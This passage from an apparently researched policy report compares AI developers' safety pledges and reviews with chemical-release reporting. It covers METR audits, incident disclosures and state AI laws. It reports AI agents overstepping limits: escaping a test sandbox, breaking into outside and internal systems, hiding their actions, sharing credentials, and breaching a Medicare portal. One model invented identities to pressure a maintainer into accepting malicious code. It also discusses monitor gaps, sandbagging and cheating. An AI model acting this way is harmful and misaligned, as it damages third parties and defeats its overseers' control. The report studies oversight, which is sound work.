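| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | Yes | No |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July. For the top three, the change is too small to mean much, especially as the institute had added one expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The fall at xAI is larger, but for the first time the company did not return the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it.

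The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it acknowledges is the main weakness. It doesn't grade the protection of model weights, the commitment with the lowest White House score, because companies so rarely disclose anything about it.

Companies could also object to some of the indicators. They get credit under one for completing the institute's own survey, and under another for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer can reasonably oppose that ban and still test its models carefully. The experts also gave a little credit to some companies that had no safety framework but had signed safety commitments, which treats a promise as partial evidence that the company kept it.

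Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the survey. The evidence includes American allegations that Z.ai and Alibaba have military ties, which both companies publicly deny. The experts also criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

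### Frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to track, because they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that, of the four companies that joined late, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks but 01.AI and MiniMax had not. IBM had instead published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

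The Future of Life Institute found that two of the original signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline.

A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the contents of twelve frameworks published after the summit. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%. The paper also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

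### Late and altered promises

The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai defers to government guidance, which the experts called "complete passivity" as a strategy for extreme risks. It says Mistral's leaders play down those risks and sometimes dismiss them. Drafting problems do not seem to have held up either company. Neither position explains why the company signed a promise to publish a framework.

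Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later weakened part of it. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026. According to the institute's experts, the company had committed to pausing on its own if the risks became too great. The new version commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing.

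By June 2026 OpenAI had similarly updated its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The experts found that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

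All four are among the eight companies whose policies METR counted in December 2025 as having conditions for halting development, though some of the changes may predate that count.

The developers cite competition as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-funded companies, including ones in the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. This argument has some merit. A factory that halves its solvent releases reduces its neighbours' exposure whatever other factories do, but if one AI developer stops, a less careful rival may take the lead and the total risk may not fall.

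But the companies could have made the same argument when they signed. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, their Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control has no exception for what competitors do. If every developer adds such an exception, a single company that carries on can release all the others from their promises when those promises would matter most.

### Practices that came before the pledges

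The evaluations of 33/50 raised four questions that also apply here. One is whether companies were already doing what they promised.

METR noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the twelve frameworks can be a result of the pledge. Those three companies also have the highest grades for their frameworks in the AI Safety Index, which makes the highest-graded frameworks the hardest to credit to the pledge. The companies that later joined 33/50 had likewise made progress before joining.

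Companies may have earned some of their points on the White House commitments for things they did before signing. When Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for extra evidence, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before anyone signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

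The team released its sources for all 480 scores, which could help narrow this down. Someone could separate the documents that predate each signature from those that came later. That would show which practices companies had already made public, but not those they had kept private.

### Companies that did not sign

It is much harder to tell whether companies that didn't sign the pledges changed as much as those that did. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and the two indices include far too few other companies for a comparison.

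Six companies appear in all three editions of the transparency index. Five signed the White House commitments, and the sixth, AI21 Labs, signed neither those nor the Seoul ones. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, while Meta fell from first of the six to last. If the pledges had made companies more open, one would expect the opposite. But AI21 Labs is only one company, and it sells mainly to businesses; companies that do so tend to score high. The index also has no scores from before the first two groups signed, because its first edition came out in October 2023.

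The AI Safety Index weakly suggests the opposite. Five of the seven Seoul signatories in it have a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories does. Between the two editions, the average score fell by 0.11 points for the six signatories scored in both and by 0.33 for the non-signatories. Both non-signatories are Chinese companies working under different rules, and both editions came out well after the summit, so these differences provide very little evidence about the effect of signing.

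Regulation complicates the comparison further, as it did for 33/50. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. More laws may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. A developer that expects such a law has a reason to improve its framework whether or not it signed a pledge.

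This question has no good answer with the data now available, and a few more editions of the indices will not provide the missing baseline.

### Targets that companies set for themselves

Public documents show that companies set their own targets, but none of the other questions can be settled outright from them. Under the Seoul text, each developer was to set its own thresholds, and the White House text did not specify how much red-teaming or security was enough.

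Participants in 33/50 also chose their own goals, but many set them in pounds, so the EPA could count the companies that missed their goals. The Future of Life Institute found that AI developers' thresholds are rarely quantitative. If a threshold has no number, the company can decide for itself whether a worrying test result crosses it, and outsiders who see the same result cannot show that the company was wrong.

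Public documents can't show how demanding the targets are, because a strict threshold and a lenient one can be worded similarly. Comparing them would require test results for the same models on the same tasks.

### Better scores without less harm

A 33/50 participant could cut its releases by burning the waste, or meet a goal set relative to production while polluting more. AI developers have even more room to improve their scores without reducing harm, because most of the scores do not measure anything that hurts people. The transparency index rose by 21 points in 2024 largely because companies filled in reports. Neither that rise nor the index's fall in 2025 is good evidence of a change in how dangerous the models were.

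The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring harm because it includes models' results on safety tests. Its experts were not reassured by these results. They stressed, among other things, that good test scores coexist with serious harm from products in use, including, according to lawsuits, suicides. The institute advises treating the test results as a minimum.

Other researchers now measure models' behaviour directly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that one tracker found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Because the tracker does not rely on what companies say about themselves, it would make a better outcome measure than any score based on documents. However, it started long after the pledges, and models may behave differently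 in tests than in use.

Growth in use can also outweigh safety improvements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but that progress is not keeping pace with deployment. If a developer halves the share of requests that get a harmful answer while the number of requests triples, harmful answers rise by 50%, yet the company could truthfully report a large improvement. To detect this, outsiders would need both the rate of harmful answers and the volume of use, measured the same way each year. Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects that has.

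## Reviews with inside access and disclosed incidents at AI developers

A developer chooses what goes into its public documents, so scores based on them can't show what it left out. In 2026 a few developers let outsiders review unpublished material. METR did much of this work, and its reviews of Anthropic resemble the EPA's site visits, in which surveyors went through a plant's records and redid its estimates.

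### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first is that the models probably are not hiding strong abilities. Others are that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would probably stop more limited kinds from causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

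In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public version.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

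So METR agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. Limited capability provides only temporary safety, because a more capable model could arrive within months. The company would then have to rely on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that during the company's review they changed some wording and details of method, but none of their conclusions.

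### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Another section of the risk report covers automated research and development (R&D), the possibility that AI speeds up AI development until people can no longer manage the risks. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already criticised the February edition for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published the original review in May together with an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

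The August edition had a different problem. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a factor of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

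The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and they had no way of learning that Anthropic was unsure whether the figure was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also judges it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

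METR published that review on 5 November alongside its own study of the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

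METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period.

| METR's estimates of the acceleration | Times the earlier rate |
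|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR thought the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

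These results only partly support the criticism of the August wording. The confidence interval includes values well below two, so METR did not show that Anthropic had passed that value. The private version does show that Anthropic made a firmer public statement than its own analysis supported.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed in general terms what it had seen but couldn't describe, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

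The company also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Outsiders can infer very little from a refusal like this, because a company might be hiding an embarrassing split or just keeping a commercially valuable one private.

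Anthropic replied partly in a letter dated 4 December to the British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee and had asked about the redactions. In it, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the missing material, saying that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

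Anthropic had also changed its position on the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most trade secrets. If fast AI research is itself dangerous, publishing how Anthropic achieved it could spread the danger to less careful companies. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee, which might have agreed to read them in private. METR and Anthropic are the only named parties who have seen both the evidence and the conclusion.

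### Access at OpenAI and Google

METR has reviewed OpenAI's models and systems on somewhat different terms. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning. This helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, though these answers were self-reported.

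OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. Sato, of METR, later listed the material that was removed, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato said that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered such a review reasonable for a public document that was not meant as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

Reviewers had deeper access in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for gaps in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read the code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

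They found several new vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page internal report. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system at the time, so the findings don't show how well it works now. Even so, a list of specific weaknesses is more useful to OpenAI's engineers than a general verdict on risk, and someone could retest each one.

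In February and March 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions other than those the report notes.

A separate test of a Google model addressed a practical obstacle to outside evaluation. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the developer its questions, and a developer that keeps them could train later models to pass. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts a trial of a "double blind" method, designed to keep each side's secrets from the other. Its thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of the organisation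 OpenMined, knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model far from Google's best, so it is better evidence about the method than about the safety of Google's models.

The table below compares four of METR's reviews.

| Review | What the evaluators worked from | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
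| OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | The model's reasoning; OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring (July–August 2026) | Code, monitor instructions, documents, about 12 interviews | The 61-page report |
| Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | The internal risk report only | Nothing redacted from the review |
| Anthropic's research pace (November 2026) | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | Most of the most informative evidence |

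Evaluators with more access generally had more material to leave out. The October review had the strictest formal terms, including a veto, but was published without redactions, probably because it drew on a single document and contained little confidential information. A review without redactions is therefore not necessarily more open than one with them.

### Tests by a government institute

Government institutes can design their own tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The institute looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether the models could tell a test from real use. Such tests are easier to repeat than a judgement based on interviews, but they cannot show how a company monitors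 its agents or whether it keeps its promises.

In August the institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the test deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without its usual safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. This too was a self-report, since the institute had set up the test, but it didn't depend on the developer deciding to publish.

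### How independent the evaluators are

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

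Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the comparison badly misleading because a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

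Later events partly support Gyges. One member of the November team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR therefore has a motive similar to that of the Gujarat auditors who feared losing clients, although its only compensation from Anthropic was free use of the company's models.

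But METR did not behave like those auditors. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. In October it criticised the August report's argument about misalignment, and in November it suggested that the same report could have included more about the acceleration. An evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have done this. Gyges is more convincing about authority, because METR can criticise the company but can't make it change anything.

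In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026). An auditor asked to confirm such a claim can offer little more than an opinion. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate specific questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work.

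This seems right, and the November assessment falls short of that standard. Readers can learn METR's conclusion, but they can't tell whether another competent team would have reached the same one.

### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Outside reviewers depend on what employees tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can talk. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

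The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

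Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly right, since a researcher could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something the rules did not allow. Either way, the next employee an evaluator wants to interview may be more careful. The interviews for METR's study of OpenAI's monitoring took place before the dismissals, so they can't show whether employees have become more careful.

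### Incidents that came out in stages

Developers have also begun to publish cases in which their AI agents misbehaved. OpenAI had published 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The history of these disclosures gives good reason to doubt that the first account of an incident is complete.

In July OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a security test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By the end of the month it had found that more outside organisations were affected than it first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). OpenAI published a fuller report in late August with many new details, including that agents had broken into its own systems and in some cases tried to hide what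 they were doing (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). According to Scientific American, agents had used an internal software tool as a message board to share passwords and assignments, and found another way to share them after the company deleted it.

Outside researchers found the next case, in which agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, going back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The company had reportedly known about it for weeks. OpenAI said publicly that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to TechRadar, and that standards for sharing incidents were overdue.

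That explanation is plausible for a laboratory experiment, but a website owner who finds unwanted edits would not look in research papers to learn who made them. Within days, the researchers had traced similar activity to at least 12 more websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents collecting exposed access keys and using them to query a public FBI crime database, and leaving each other links on a teacher's chemistry wiki. The researchers inferred from the traces that OpenAI had built these agents.

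In the most serious delay, the Australian government did not learn until September that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Officials therefore could not investigate the breach or warn anyone for about three months. The Australian magazine Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

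Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was also incomplete. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, so the outside review helped to expose the error before the reviewers had read the files.

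Some AI developers have issued corrections without outside prompting. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic used its August risk report to disclose an eleven-month lapse in a safeguard against biological weapons and to downgrade its February verdict. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but anyone who relied on the February report was given too much reassurance.

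### Why the cases can't show how often agents misbehave

Each of these cases shows that a particular failure is possible, and several show that a developer's account was incomplete. They don't show how common such failures are, because

published cases = incidents × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose company A has 40 incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes half of those, so it publishes 16. Company B has 200, notices 20% and publishes a tenth of those, so it publishes 4. Company A looks four times worse, although B has five times as many incidents. The greenhouse gas registry misled readers in much the same way, since companies chose which projects to report.

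METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's documents about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company discloses, so they can't show whose agents misbehave more often. METR warns that companies often publish too little about an incident to make it easy to grade.

The cases also differ in kind. OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents that involved different failures.

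To estimate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many chances the agents had to misbehave. Anthropic has provided some of this information. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million records is one per 120 million. But Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and many of those records probably come from settings where Claude could not have reached the internet. The first search covered only hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, and it found three incidents in 141,000 records, or one per 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they are based on nearly the same incidents.

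## Which features of chemical release reporting AI would need

Nobody can compare Anthropic's incident rates with another company's, because no rule requires other developers to search their records in the same way or disclose how many records they searched. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) gave researchers comparable figures for thousands of plants, although the plants produced the figures themselves. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require some reporting from AI developers. These laws share several of the TRI's features, but researchers trying to repeat the 33/50 studies with AI developers would still be unable to get past the early stages.

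### The reporting laws and their status

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

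*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies get the power to check their claims (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the result as "disclosure of intentions".

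Two other states have followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that only Illinois's requires an outside audit.

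| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred | Required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
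| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year |

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these providers. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm, and calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

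The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### A unit to count

In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that American industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. He recalled that "industry went haywire" and that companies called the figure paranoid. According to Graham and Miller, the first Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much. Because the reports measured a defined quantity, they showed how wrong the earlier guesses had been, and the EPA could later set a goal of a 50% reduction and check whether industry had met it.

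The closest thing to a pound in the American AI laws is the critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result;
- a catastrophic risk becomes a reality, which means at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is injured or dies;
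- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

This definition leaves out most of what has happened. A thief could copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident if nobody was hurt. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover OpenAI's escaped agents either, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considers its narrow scope a mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026.

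SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, broader definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it damages property. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company had no duty to report. The European Code is broader still and covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not they injure anyone.

### Thresholds and a regular form

A plant above the TRI's thresholds has to file even if it releases nothing, so economists could tell a clean plant from one with no data. SB 53 requires an incident report only when a developer discovers an incident, so a year without a report could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody was looking or that the developer illegally failed to report. It would cost very little to have each developer above the threshold file a yearly form that gives a zero where there is nothing to report.

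The TRI's thresholds also vary with the hazard. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) gives much lower thresholds for some substances: 10 or 100 pounds for certain chemicals of special concern and a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The AI laws rely on computing power and revenue, which are easy to define but are poor measures of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

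Every plant fills in the same numerical fields on a TRI form, so anyone can add up the answers. SB 53's incident form, by contrast, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The company does not have to name the model, explain how it found the problem or say how much the model was being used. New York's form requires the same four items.

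The longer documents are no easier to compare. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but a State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about managing their risks. Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These summaries are the only regular reports in the law, and they are confidential.

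New York has the easiest route to better reporting. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information gathered after an incident. The office could write a proper reporting form without waiting for another law.

### Companies that never pledged, and the years before a pledge

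Companies covered by the TRI had to report whether or not they joined 33/50, so studies of the programme could compare participants with non-participants. The state AI laws likewise apply to any developer above their thresholds, even one that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. In practice, they may constrain foreign developers less, because New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the country.

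Data from before the pledge are harder to supply. The TRI's figures for 1988 to 1990 showed that future participants were already cutting their releases faster than other companies. SB 53 took effect more than two years after the first White House pledges and more than a year after Seoul, so reports under it can't show what developers were doing before those pledges. The timing is better for the commitment of September 2026. The companies' new control standards are due in January 2027, so 2026 could serve as a baseline year, but the state will have few incidents on file because the definition is so narrow.

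AI developers that have kept records of what their agents did can search them again with better tools. Factories had no such option, because fumes that went unmeasured in 1988 cannot be measured now. When Anthropic searched its old records, it found an incident from January that it had missed. A law could require developers to keep such records for a few years, with rules to protect users' privacy, and to produce a baseline from them. This would not supply the missing baseline for 2023, but it would provide one for the next pledge.

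### Publication by facility

Because the TRI publishes each plant's figures under its own name, others could use them in ways the EPA had not planned. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where anyone could enter a postcode and see the local polluters ranked, which cost about $450,000 to set up. Graham and Miller report that the president of the chemical manufacturers' association almost immediately warned members that they would have to start making further cuts. The economists who studied 33/50 also needed plant-level figures, because the estimated effect was much larger when they separated the plants with their own commitments from the rest of the company.

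California, by contrast, exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals once a year. New York will start a similar annual report in 2028. If California reported seven incidents, nobody outside the government could tell whether one company had all of them or seven had one each, or compare companies that had signed a pledge with those that had not.

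The AI equivalent of a facility would be one model in one setting, such as a public chatbot, an agent sold to businesses or a coding agent used inside the company. If a company reported only a total, an improvement in its public product could hide a worsening problem in internal use.

### Signatures, penalties and trade secrets

The EPA's audits found that the TRI's signature rule did not make the estimates accurate. But according to Graham and Miller, it meant that executives had to add up the numbers from all of their factories and sign them, and they often saw the national total for the first time. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, but it does not require a named person to certify anything. New York makes each large developer name three contacts to answer the state's questions, but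 they could be quite junior. Requiring a senior executive's signature would easily close this gap, and it would be useful mainly because the executive would have to ask where the numbers came from.

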